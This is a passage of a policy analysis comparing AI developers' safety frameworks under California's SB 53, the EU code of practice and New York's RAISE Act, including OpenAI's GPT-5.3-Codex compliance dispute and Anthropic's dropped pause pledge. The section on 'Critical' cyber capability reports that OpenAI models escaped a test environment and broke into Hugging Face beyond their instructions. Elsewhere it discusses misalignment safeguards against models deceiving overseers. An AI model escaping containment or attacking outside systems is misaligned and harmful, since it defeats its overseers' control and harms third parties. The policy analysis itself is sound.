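Meta and xAI are better tests of whether the duty improved the frameworks. In December 2025, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) credited both with meaningful steps. It found Meta's framework relatively comprehensive and the only one with thresholds based on outcomes. However, it judged that Meta had set the trigger for mitigation too high and had not made clear who decides. It found xAI's framework narrow, with no account of what happens when a model breaches a threshold. By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute noted that Meta had added detail on how it identifies risks and models threats. Meta's overall rank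 rose from sixth to fourth, while xAI's fell from fourth to seventh. Both companies were subject to SB 53 throughout, yet the panel's rankings of their wider safety practices moved in opposite directions.

Mistral, the leading European developer, is the clearest case of a company that still has no public framework. It signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, and METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists it among the signatories that had not published one. It also signed the EU code, but the code does not require it to publish its whole framework, and its revenue is probably too low to make it a large frontier developer under California law. Mistral may well have sent the AI Office a framework, but the public cannot tell. The Future of Life Institute was still urging it to publish one in July 2026.

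The Chinese developers are harder to classify. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, made the Seoul promise and is also on METR's list. The Future of Life Institute says Z.ai's rating, like Alibaba's and DeepSeek's, largely reflects Chinese regulation rather than the company's own initiative. Alibaba's group revenue is far above $500 million, so whether SB 53 covers it fully depends on how much computing it has used in training. DeepSeek and Z.ai are much smaller and could fall below the revenue threshold as well as the computing one. The EU rules are more likely to cover all three because they have a lower computing threshold and no revenue test, but they apply only if the company places the model on the EU market.

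### Anthropic's compliance framework and its Responsible Scaling Policy

On 19 December 2025, Anthropic became the first major AI company to set out its plan for complying with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic called the plan its Frontier Compliance Framework (FCF). It also kept its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which dates from September 2023.

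Anthropic described most of the FCF as "an evolution of practices we've followed for years", which is a fairer description of some parts than of others. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), the thresholds in RSP 2.2, the version in force at the time, covered only CBRN weapons and autonomous AI research. The table compares these thresholds with the contents of the FCF as Anthropic announced them.

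| Subject | RSP 2.2 | FCF | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Two capability thresholds | Capability tiers and mitigations | Mostly restated |
| Cyber offence | No capability threshold | Capability tiers and mitigations | New as a tiered risk |
| Sabotage and loss of control | A checkpoint for autonomous capabilities | A risk category with its own tiers | Expanded |
| Automated AI research | Two capability thresholds | Not on Anthropic's list of risks | Absent as a separate category |
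| Security of model weights | A security standard tied to capability | Protection of weights | Restated |
| Harmful manipulation | No capability threshold | Not on Anthropic's list of risks | Absent from both |
| Legal force | Voluntary | Binding under SB 53 | New |

The additions follow SB 53, which lists cyberattacks and evasion of a developer's control in its definition of catastrophic risk. The FCF, which the law enforces, has a category for each. Neither SB 53 nor the FCF lists the risk that a model could speed up the development of its successors by automating AI research, though Anthropic had earlier given that risk two thresholds of its own. Anthropic may deal with some of the same capabilities under loss of control.

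The restated parts also remained vague in places. In RSP 2.2, Anthropic said it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold" for CBRN weapons. It shared a more detailed list of worrying capabilities only with selected organisations. Seven months after the FCF appeared, the Future of Life Institute was still asking Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones, a change SB 53 did not require.

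A short entry such as "protection of weights" can leave open which attackers the protection is meant to stop. In May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote in its RSP so that its main security standard no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders, such as an employee trying to steal a model. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it secures unreleased weights, and a company could do so honestly whether or not its standard covered such insiders.

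### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI took longer, announcing its framework on 28 May (OpenAI, 2026), almost five months after SB 53 took effect and about nine weeks before the Commission could enforce the EU rules. Marchetti, in *OpenAI Publishes Frontier Governance Framework Aligning with California and EU AI Regulations*, describes it as the company's first public document to map its practices onto the two regimes. If so, OpenAI presumably relied on its Preparedness Framework until then. The Act does not require a framework to cite it, so this was not necessarily a breach.

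OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the frontier AI framework that California's SB 53 requires and the public summary of its framework that OpenAI must publish in Europe under the code. Its definition of systemic risk is broad enough for both laws and uses California's figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion. It covers the code's four risks and sets out three tiers of capability for three of them.

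For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches the second tier when it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. It reaches the third when it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can make a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention. In cyber offence, the third tier includes models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention. By April 2025, OpenAI was testing for capabilities in both areas and for AI self-improvement.

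The newer material is much less developed. OpenAI says its tiers for loss of control "remain exploratory" except for AI self-improvement, which it already tested for. It gives no tiers for harmful manipulation and argues that monitoring after release works better than testing before it. Marchetti reports that OpenAI had dropped manipulation from the Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The EU code therefore brought the subject back into a published framework, though so far OpenAI has committed to little more than studying it.

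Checked against SB 53's ten topics, OpenAI's framework has something on each, but the entries vary a good deal:

- **Fairly specific:** OpenAI names the standards it draws on, describes how it encrypts model weights and controls access to them, and sets out who may propose changes to the framework. It promises to publish material changes with reasons within 30 days, the period that SB 53 allows.
- **Loose:** OpenAI says it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts". It covers internally used models only "in some cases", where a model might get around oversight.

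OpenAI makes a stronger commitment on release, saying it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds enough safeguards to bring the risk down. The EU code requires this commitment, but SB 53 does not. OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a threshold by "a holistic judgment", so an outsider with all the test results might still be unable to tell whether the company had kept its commitment.

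### Why keep two documents

Both companies give similar reasons for separating the legal document from the voluntary one. Anthropic says the RSP will express what it thinks best practice should be, even where that exceeds or differs from legal requirements. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework may use a different definition of catastrophic risk and does not depend on the laws' computing thresholds. The framework can therefore cover a dangerous model trained with less compute than those thresholds.

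Liability is probably another reason, although neither company gives it. Suppose a company promises that outsiders will review every risk report, and one review does not happen. The Attorney General can seek a penalty if the promise is in the company's SB 53 framework, whereas the company mainly risks embarrassment if it is in a voluntary policy. A careful lawyer would therefore put the ambitious promises in the voluntary policy and limit the SB 53 framework to what the statute requires.

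Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) fits that division, with sections on a safety roadmap, external review of risk reports, recommendations for the whole industry, and commitments that depend on what competitors do. A voluntary policy is also easier to revise than an SB 53 framework, for which the developer must publish a justification of each material change. METR's *Published company policies* lists five versions of Anthropic's policy from 3.0 onwards, the first from February 2026.

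The legal framework and a company's voluntary policies are not fully separate. SB 53's ban on misleading statements also covers statements outside the framework, so a company could get into trouble over a voluntary policy it had quietly stopped following. OpenAI refers readers of its legal framework to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more on who approves releases, and says that the two together describe its practices. A court might have to decide how much of the voluntary document this makes part of the legal framework.

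This arrangement makes it harder for the public to tell what a company has bound itself to do, because readers must work out which document contains the promise. Some critics treat the voluntary policies as the source of the important promises, and the Future of Life Institute objected in 2026 that Anthropic had retreated from its commitment to pause in RSP 3.0.

New York's RAISE Act has had little visible effect on developers' frameworks. OpenAI does not name it in the Frontier Governance Framework, and neither does xAI in its December or June text. Anthropic's February 2026 post introducing RSP 3.0 lists the Act with SB 53 and the EU code as requirements that the company addresses through documents including the FCF. Companies had little reason to write a New York version early, since the amended Act's framework requirements differ from California's mainly in asking for descriptions "in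 detail". A company preparing for that wording would have made its framework more specific during 2026, but xAI made its framework less specific.

### Whether signing the EU code made a difference

Most large developers signed the code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. Meta refused in July 2025, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which requires a framework, so it has the same framework obligations as a company that signed the whole code.

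Meta did not sign the code, so this looks like a natural experiment. If the code shapes safety frameworks, the signatories' frameworks should have moved towards its structure, while Meta's should not have.

xAI's did move. It rewrote its framework with effect from 30 June 2026, about a month before the Commission's enforcement powers began. In the new version xAI adds harmful manipulation as a fourth risk and says in a footnote that it has taken the terminology from the code. It adopts the code's sequence of identifying risks, analysing them and deciding whether they are acceptable. It also promises to go ahead with a model only if they are. In December xAI had said merely that it would "balance various factors", and that the benefits of a release might outweigh the risks shown by a benchmark.

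But xAI also removed the most concrete parts of the older text. The December framework named the tests it used, including a virology exam written by specialists and a set of 40 hacking challenges. It also had two numerical criteria for release. One was the lax MASK limit on dishonesty, carried over from August, and the other required a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The June framework names no tests and has no numbers. The MASK limit was no great loss, but an investigator could have checked whether a model met the limit on restricted answers.

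xAI's June text also shares several sentences with the framework that OpenAI had published a month earlier. Both companies write that their view of remaining risk "takes account of the scale and probability of harm", and the rest of that sentence and all of the next are identical. In the second sentence, each company says that it reviews "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category", but only OpenAI's framework sets out such tiers. xAI may have copied OpenAI, or both may have used a common template. In either case, readers can learn little from the passage about how xAI makes decisions.

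The June version of xAI's framework does not mention California's SB 53, and it covers two of the law's topics less fully than the December version did. In December, xAI included a short passage on third-party review and said it would look at risks such as evasion of oversight before using a model widely in-house. The June version has no comparable passage on either topic.

The other signatories followed the code less uniformly. Google DeepMind's framework now covers manipulation, misalignment and internal deployment, according to the Future of Life Institute, and OpenAI's covers manipulation. Anthropic also signed, but it did not list manipulation among the risks when it announced the FCF. Meta published a fuller framework without signing the code. The panel gave Meta a C- for frameworks, below three signatories but above xAI and Mistral.

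The frameworks diverged, but the differences did not match who had signed the code. The comparison between signers and non-signers is also weaker than it looks, for two reasons. Meta remains subject to Article 55 and SB 53, so it avoided only the code's particular way of showing compliance. And a company that expects to do badly under a code has more reason to refuse it. We can say only that the code gave xAI and OpenAI a structure and one extra risk to consider.

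### How the frameworks score

The most detailed assessment of these documents, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* by researchers at SaferAI, dates from just before the compliance frameworks appeared. It scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

Under this approach, an ideal framework starts with a stated limit on how much risk the company will accept. The company then sets pairs of measurable conditions. For instance, if a model scores above a certain level on a test of dangerous knowledge, its safeguards must block a certain share of attempts to misuse it. If the company cannot meet the second condition, it stops.

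No framework came close to that. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers also worked out what a company would score if it adopted the best practice found anywhere among its peers on every criterion:

| Area | Median score | Score with the best existing practices |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
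| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The last column bears on the argument about minimum standards. SB 53 did not require every company to do what at least one competitor had already promised. Such a requirement could have tripled the median without adding any commitment new to the industry.

The weakest areas were:

- **Unknown risks.** Most companies scored near zero on looking for dangers outside their predefined categories.
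- **Risk tolerance.** Every company scored below 25% on saying how much risk it would accept. Words such as "severe" and "acceptable" usually had no measurable meaning.
- **Loss of control.** Companies tended to describe research they hoped to do rather than safeguards.
- **Independent oversight.** Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described in detail something like an executive in charge of risk.

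The scores are limited because the researchers checked only whether documents contained commitments, not how good the commitments were or what the companies did, so a company with sound practices but a short document would score badly. The researchers also acknowledge that the benchmark is demanding for a young field.

Nobody appears to have repeated the exercise on the frameworks that companies wrote for SB 53 and the code. The closest equivalent is the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, which makes similar criticisms but uses a different method, so the numbers are not comparable. The institute found that five companies had published or updated fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached, but that these sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear decision-making authority.

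The new texts support this, with some exceptions on governance. OpenAI now says which of its companies is responsible for compliance in the United States and which in Europe, and which boards oversee the framework. OpenAI and xAI both promise to keep risk at acceptable levels, but neither says what probability and severity of harm would be unacceptable. SaferAI had found the same gap across the industry.

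### Restated promises that the law can enforce

One criticism of the compliance frameworks is that they are existing policies with new titles. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington research institute CSIS, finds that the American proposals that became law were the modest ones that mirror industry practice. Anthropic more or less agreed when it published the FCF, but saw the law's purpose as preventing companies from quietly abandoning those practices when competition increased.

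Google's delay over Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that a company in a hurry could give little weight to a voluntary promise. A large developer that ignores its own framework now breaks the law, even if the framework was written before the law existed. Comparing the texts of frameworks will miss this effect if only the consequences of breaking them have changed.

The strength of this reply depends on what the company has promised. If xAI had released a model in early 2026 that answered one restricted question in ten, it would have failed the criterion in its December framework, and the Attorney General could have cited the number. Under the June framework, the state would have to show that xAI had wrongly judged a risk to be acceptable, by a standard that xAI does not publish. It was already legally unclear what would count as breaking a framework, as SaferAI's researchers noted, and vaguer frameworks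 make this harder to settle.

This also gives companies a reason to promise less. Before 2026, a precise threshold was good publicity, and missing it had few consequences. SB 53 added a possible penalty for missing it but no reward for being precise. xAI's June rewrite is consistent with companies responding to this incentive, but it is a single case, and the wish to follow the EU code explains much of it equally well. Anthropic instead promised more, adding tiers for cyber offence to a document it could be penalised for breaking.

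## The duty to follow the framework, and the freedom to change it

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to follow a framework it writes itself, but lets the developer change it if it publishes and justifies any material change within 30 days. The duty to comply therefore matters most when a promise has become inconvenient and the company has not yet changed it. In February 2026, OpenAI relied on a disputed reading of one of its promises, and Anthropic rewrote one of its promises.

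### What a developer may change

The Act, as AGORA reproduces it, does not require the new version of a framework to be as strict as the old one, and no official has to approve it. The Act does not define "material" or specify what makes a justification adequate. A company may raise the test score at which it treats a model as dangerous, stop using a test, or replace a numerical limit with its managers' judgement, but its framework must still cover all ten topics that the Act lists. If a company releases a model in breach of its framework, rewriting the framework afterwards does not cure the breach.

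The 30 days appear to run from the change itself. If a company relaxed a limit on 1 March and the next day released a model that would have failed the old limit, it could wait until 31 March to publish the new one. Until then, outsiders would be judging the release by the old limit. A court might hold that the published version binds the company until it publishes another, but the Act does not settle the point.

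A company can also redact its published framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify the redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

There are other ways to weaken a commitment, and the Act treats them differently:

| What the company does | Does SB 53 allow it? | Must the company publish and justify it? |
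|---|---|---|
| Relaxes a limit in its SB 53 framework | Yes | Yes, within 30 days, if the change is material |
| Drops one of the ten topics | No | Does not arise |
| Releases a model in breach of its current framework | No | Does not arise |
| Keeps a promise in a voluntary policy and out of the framework | Yes | No |
| Relaxes a voluntary policy | Yes, if it does not mislead anyone about how it manages catastrophic risk | No |
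| Reads an unclear clause in its own favour | Only if the reading is correct | No |
| Uses an exception already in the framework | Yes | Only if the exception requires it |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains an exception of this kind, which lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm this rigorously and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It also promises to announce the change and to remain more protective than the competitor. A developer with such a clause in its SB 53 framework could weaken its safeguards without modifying the framework, so the duty to justify modifications would not apply.

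### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first public test of the duty to comply came within six weeks of the Act taking effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before release for models with "High" dangerous capability, and also during development for those at the "Critical" level. In the system card, OpenAI said this was the first model it had treated as High in cybersecurity at launch. It had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level, but could not rule it out.

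OpenAI's framework requires several safeguards for a model rated High in cybersecurity. Some address misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, for instance by deceiving the people who oversee it. OpenAI requires these for "large-scale internal deployment", meaning extensive use inside the company.

Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only for models that combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently for long periods, and that its tests and internal experts had not found such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. It conceded that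 the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the system card.

Both readings have some support in the text. OpenAI's table of requirements has one column for the risk and another for the safeguards. The words OpenAI relied on, "in conjunction with", are in the risk column, where OpenAI explains that an autonomous model able to break through technical controls could undermine its management of every other risk. The safeguards column requires protection against misalignment without any condition about autonomy, which favours The Midas Project. OpenAI can answer that this safeguard is meant to address the risk in the neighbouring column and has no purpose where that risk is absent. A second table, on capabilities OpenAI was still researching, gives this answer some support. Its entry on long-range autonomy calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a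 model is also High in any category.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the wording ambiguous. He thought that instead of claiming ambiguity, OpenAI should have admitted that it had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule in advance. OpenAI had time to do so, since Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported the company's warning on 10 December, eight weeks before the launch.

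The two sides also disagreed about the model's long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this and relied on proxy tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

The same tests might have satisfied the framework even on The Midas Project's reading. In an appendix, OpenAI lists five kinds of argument that a misaligned model could not cause severe harm, including that the model lacks the autonomy to do so. OpenAI could have accepted that the clause applied and made this argument in a safeguards report. The dispute would then have been about whether the proxy tests were good enough, which matters more for safety than the layout of a table.

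SB 53 has a good-faith exception for misleading statements, so OpenAI's claim to have complied probably did not violate the Act as long as its reading of the clause was reasonable, but the duty to comply has no such exception. A court would have to decide what OpenAI's clause required, and on the face of the Act an honest misreading would be no defence.

The court would also have to decide whether the Preparedness Framework was OpenAI's SB 53 framework at all, since OpenAI did not publish its Frontier Governance Framework until May. In its statement to Nolan, OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with SB 53, and it did not dispute that the Preparedness Framework bound it. But the Preparedness Framework concerns harm on a much larger scale than the Act does, defining severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

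The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No court or regulator appears to have publicly ruled on the allegation since. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 only requires a company to follow a plan it chose itself or change that plan openly.

### Whether OpenAI's models had reached "Critical"

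In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had escaped a test environment and broken into another AI company, Hugging Face. Several experts told Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, that the models seemed to have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model can reach that level in either of two ways:

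- equipped with tools but without human help, it can find unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them;
- given only a general goal, it can devise a novel attack on well-defended targets and carry it out from start to finish.

OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" of a model at this level until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

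Calvin said it "looks awfully like" OpenAI's internally deployed model met the definition, and asked whether OpenAI disputed this. Johnston thought a plain reading supported the same conclusion, because the models had worked through a weekend, trying different approaches and combining several unknown flaws. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the attack did not cross the threshold, OpenAI needed to explain much more about how it worked. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the level. A spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report after a review.

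Johnston acknowledged that the phrase "of all severity levels" left room for dispute, because the flaws the models exploited may not have included the most serious kind. But that phrase appears only in the first definition, and the attack comes closer to the second. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI had told the models to hack as part of a test, but had not told them to leave the test environment or attack another company. OpenAI could still argue that the strategy was not novel, or that the targets were not well defended. It would have a harder time arguing that switching off the models' safety filters for the test made the result not count, because the framework itself calls for testing dangerous capabilities on versions of a model that almost never refuse.

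OpenAI gave a partial answer on 7 August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), saying it had assessed its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High and not Critical. It did not explain the assessment or separately mention the unreleased model that had taken part in the attack. It also said it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, a forthcoming model that was not involved in the attack.

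OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule out that level, and it now took the same precautionary approach to Astra. By that standard, OpenAI should have treated the unreleased model as Critical unless it could rule out that level after an autonomous break-in at another company. The attack does not prove that the model was Critical, but outsiders could not check OpenAI's conclusion from its post.

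Astra also raised the question of what "halt" means. OpenAI paused only the internal work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required, but a slowdown is less than a halt. Read literally, though, the framework requires a halt only until OpenAI has "specified" the safeguards, so OpenAI could write down a standard and then resume. A separate clause requires safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk during development, but OpenAI's leadership decides what is sufficient, subject to board oversight.

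California would have had difficulty enforcing a halt in any case. Since 28 May, OpenAI's framework for SB 53 has been the Frontier Governance Framework. In it, OpenAI defines its top tier of cyber capability in almost the same words as the Critical level, but the tiers and the mitigations section contain no promise to halt. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model while its remaining risk is unacceptable, and says it may approve a model with acceptable risk for continued development. That implies some limit on development, but a much less definite one than a promise to halt.

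The new document seems to have changed the promise's legal status but not its wording. In February, Nolan reported The Midas Project's allegation as concerning commitments that California law had made binding, but in July she described the Preparedness Framework as voluntary.

If the Preparedness Framework was OpenAI's SB 53 framework until May, replacing it with a text that lacked the halt was arguably a material modification, and OpenAI owed the public a justification. In the announcement, OpenAI said only that the new document applies "relevant parts" of the older approach to specific legal obligations, and did not mention the halt. OpenAI could reply that it had modified nothing, because the Preparedness Framework remained company policy.

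Johnston also returned to the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. The models that attacked Hugging Face had reportedly worked alone for days, so even on OpenAI's reading of the framework they would seem to need the misalignment safeguards. OpenAI may have had some of these in place. It said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring had concentrated on internal deployments of frontier models and on frontier training runs. It had not monitored every run in which a model used tools. The framework requires the safeguards for large-scale internal deployment, and OpenAI could argue that a test is not a deployment.

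### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic openly changed its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Version 3.0 dropped a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

A reasonable argument for such a condition is that a pause by Anthropic alone may do little to reduce the danger if a less careful company is about to build an equally dangerous model. But the condition makes a pause least likely in a close race, when companies are under the most pressure to skimp on safeguards.

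SB 53 does not seem to have prevented Anthropic from dropping its pledge to pause, because the pledge was in its voluntary policy. Anthropic's December 2025 announcement of its Frontier Compliance Framework, which the state can enforce, did not mention a commitment to pause. If the framework contained none, Anthropic could drop the pledge without modifying the framework, and the Act did not require it to justify the change.

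In that announcement Anthropic wrote that SB 53 "ensures these commitments can't be abandoned quietly later", when models improve or competition grows. It was referring to transparency practices, which did not include the pause. Anthropic also made the February change openly by publishing the new policy, and the press reported it. Still, a reader could easily have taken the sentence as an assurance about Anthropic's safety promises in general, and the law did not protect the promise to pause, which competition had strained the most.

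Competition explains the change better than the law does, since Anthropic made the pause depend on its lead over competitors. A company might drop a promise once it can be penalised for breaking it, but Anthropic already avoided most of the liability by keeping the pledge in a voluntary policy. Some exposure remained under the ban on misleading statements, though a company that means to keep a pledge does not breach that ban by publishing it.

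### OpenAI's rewrite of the Preparedness Framework

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework, saying it needed an approach that went beyond the current text. It wanted the framework to combine monitoring, security and alignment (work on making models behave as intended) across training and deployment. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes the plan as a rewrite.

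One reason OpenAI gave for the rewrite, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, was that its models were approaching or crossing thresholds in a document that largely dated from 2023. OpenAI said the tighter measures were part of a broader effort and not solely a response to the attack. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that OpenAI acknowledged its earlier safety assumptions had not been strong enough. OpenAI's own post did not mention any law.

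The rewrite came later than OpenAI had planned. In April 2025, the company wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. By the time it announced the rewrite, it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached that level. It gave no date for the new version. The measures it described were stricter than before, but it did not say whether it would keep its promise to halt development.

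Because the Preparedness Framework is now a voluntary policy, SB 53 does not require OpenAI to justify the rewrite unless the company also made a material change to the Frontier Governance Framework.

A company can also change how it carries out a framework without changing the text. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains. The Preparedness Framework does not require a separate team. It assigns oversight to a Safety Advisory Group, whose members OpenAI's leadership appoints, and the leadership can make decisions without the group's participation. Reorganising the staff would therefore break the framework only if the company then failed to do what the text requires.

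### Whether the laws froze practice

Companies kept revising their safety policies in 2026, which suggests that the laws had not fixed existing practice in place. xAI rewrote its SB 53 framework in June, Anthropic replaced its voluntary policy, and OpenAI added a second framework before announcing a rewrite of the first. But Anthropic and OpenAI revised documents that SB 53 does not directly govern. Their legally required frameworks were only months old and had had little time to change.

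The laws also did not keep developers from weakening their voluntary promises. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development as models approached certain red lines, while suggesting in public that they were open to pausing.

These four also received the index's highest grades for safety frameworks. A company can retreat from a promise and still have a better framework than one that never made it. METR lists conditions for halting deployment and development among the common elements of safety policies, and a company without a published policy has no such promise to weaken. The grades are the experts' judgements, and the same panel might have graded these frameworks differently under another scheme.

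Some of this weakening may predate SB 53. In April 2025, OpenAI added an exception for competitors with weaker safeguards and removed manipulation from its framework. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported the removal at the time. No frontier AI law yet penalized the company for breaking its promises.

SB 53 could not have kept developers' promises to pause in place, because the ten topics it requires a framework to cover do not include a condition for stopping. The EU code does include one, so Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which signed it, must still make a version of the promise to the AI Office.

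### Vaguer promises or costlier retreats

The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute shows why an enforceable framework may lead companies to make fewer specific promises. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of a violation because the Preparedness Framework named a particular safeguard for a particular level of capability. If OpenAI had promised only "appropriate measures", the group would have had much less to cite.

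But companies were writing vague frameworks before anyone could enforce them, so SB 53 at most strengthened an existing tendency. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the April 2025 version, found the High threshold for cybersecurity vague, the Critical threshold extremely high, and the level of assurance required of the safeguards against misuse very unclear.

The same dispute supports the argument that the law makes it riskier for a company to break a promise. The Midas Project could cite a statute, and a journalist could ask the Attorney General about it. OpenAI had to state publicly that it had complied, and SB 53 penalises large developers for misleading statements of that kind. This probably gives companies some reason to check their frameworks before a release, even though no known penalty has followed.

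SB 53 does less to expose a promise that a company removes. OpenAI was already publishing its changes. Its April 2025 framework lists twelve, gives reasons for several, and mentions the removal of persuasion and the lower priority of safety drills. Other companies may be less forthcoming, and SB 53 would at least require them to publish the new text and a justification. But Zhu found that companies' accounts of their revisions still left most material changes unclear after SB 53 took effect. The law also does not require companies to keep earlier versions of their frameworks online, so the public may depend on outsiders to save copies and compare them.

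On this evidence, the Act is more effective against a company that breaks a promise than against one that withdraws it first. The Midas Project could allege a violation over GPT-5.3-Codex, but when Anthropic dropped its pause pledge, critics could object only on policy grounds. A law could close this gap by setting some thresholds itself. OpenAI has called for something similar at national level, arguing that AI-accelerated development "demands more than voluntary commitments" and that governments should set shared safety bars for when to slow or stop development. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI also wants a stricter SB 53.

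## Reports on individual models

A company describes in its framework how it will handle its models in general. Outsiders learn what it did with a particular model mostly from the report it publishes with the release. SB 53 made a public report compulsory for frontier models, and the EU code introduced a much longer report that goes to the AI Office.

### The transparency report and the Model Report

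*California SB 53* (State of California, 2025) requires summaries only of the risk assessments that a large frontier developer "conducted pursuant to" its own framework. A developer whose framework commits it to few tests therefore has little to report. Developers also influence when an existing model needs a new report, because their frameworks set out how they decide that a model is "substantially modified enough" to need one.

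The Model Report under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires far more detail than California does. Suppose a developer tests whether its model can help a novice plan the release of a pathogen. In California, the developer could report that it ran the test and that the model stayed below the company's threshold. Under the Code, it would also have to explain how it ran and scored the test, how it tried to draw out the model's full ability, and how the model compared with people, where such a comparison exists. It would have to attach at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, and supply more if the AI Office asked.

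A provider must also justify its decision to go ahead in the Model Report. It has to explain in detail why the remaining risks are acceptable, describe the safety margin it allowed, and state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. It must also describe the limits of its safeguards, specify which attackers its security is meant to stop, and outline how it intends to develop the model over the following six months. SB 53 does not require developers to provide any of this information.

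| | SB 53 transparency report | EU Model Report |
|---|---|---|
| Who owes the full version | Large frontier developers | Signatories of the code's safety chapter |
| When | At or before deployment | Before the model goes on the EU market, with later updates |
| Test results | A summary | All results relevant to systemic risk, with methods and samples |
| Reasons for going ahead | Not required | Detailed justification, including safety margins |
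| Outside evaluators | The extent of their involvement | Their access, their influence on the decision, and any available reports |
| Secrets | The developer may redact | EU confidentiality rules bind the AI Office |
| Who reads it | Anyone | The AI Office |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) draws the same contrast between public disclosure in California and disclosure to regulators in Europe. Signatories must publish a summary of a Model Report only where necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. The documentation Article 53 requires for all general-purpose models is not public either.

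California lets developers redact transparency reports on the same grounds as frameworks, but they may rarely need to, because leaving an embarrassing detail out of a summary is not redaction. The Act limits such omissions by banning materially misleading statements, which would include a summary that gave a false impression of the results.

Neither report gets a thorough independent check. Anyone can read the Californian report and compare it with the company's framework, but readers have no right to see the data behind it. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030. The California State Assembly lists their removal among the changes that narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that without a strong requirement for third-party verification, the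 state may enforce the Act only in fairly egregious cases. That seems plausible, since the Attorney General would first need a reason to suspect that a summary was wrong.

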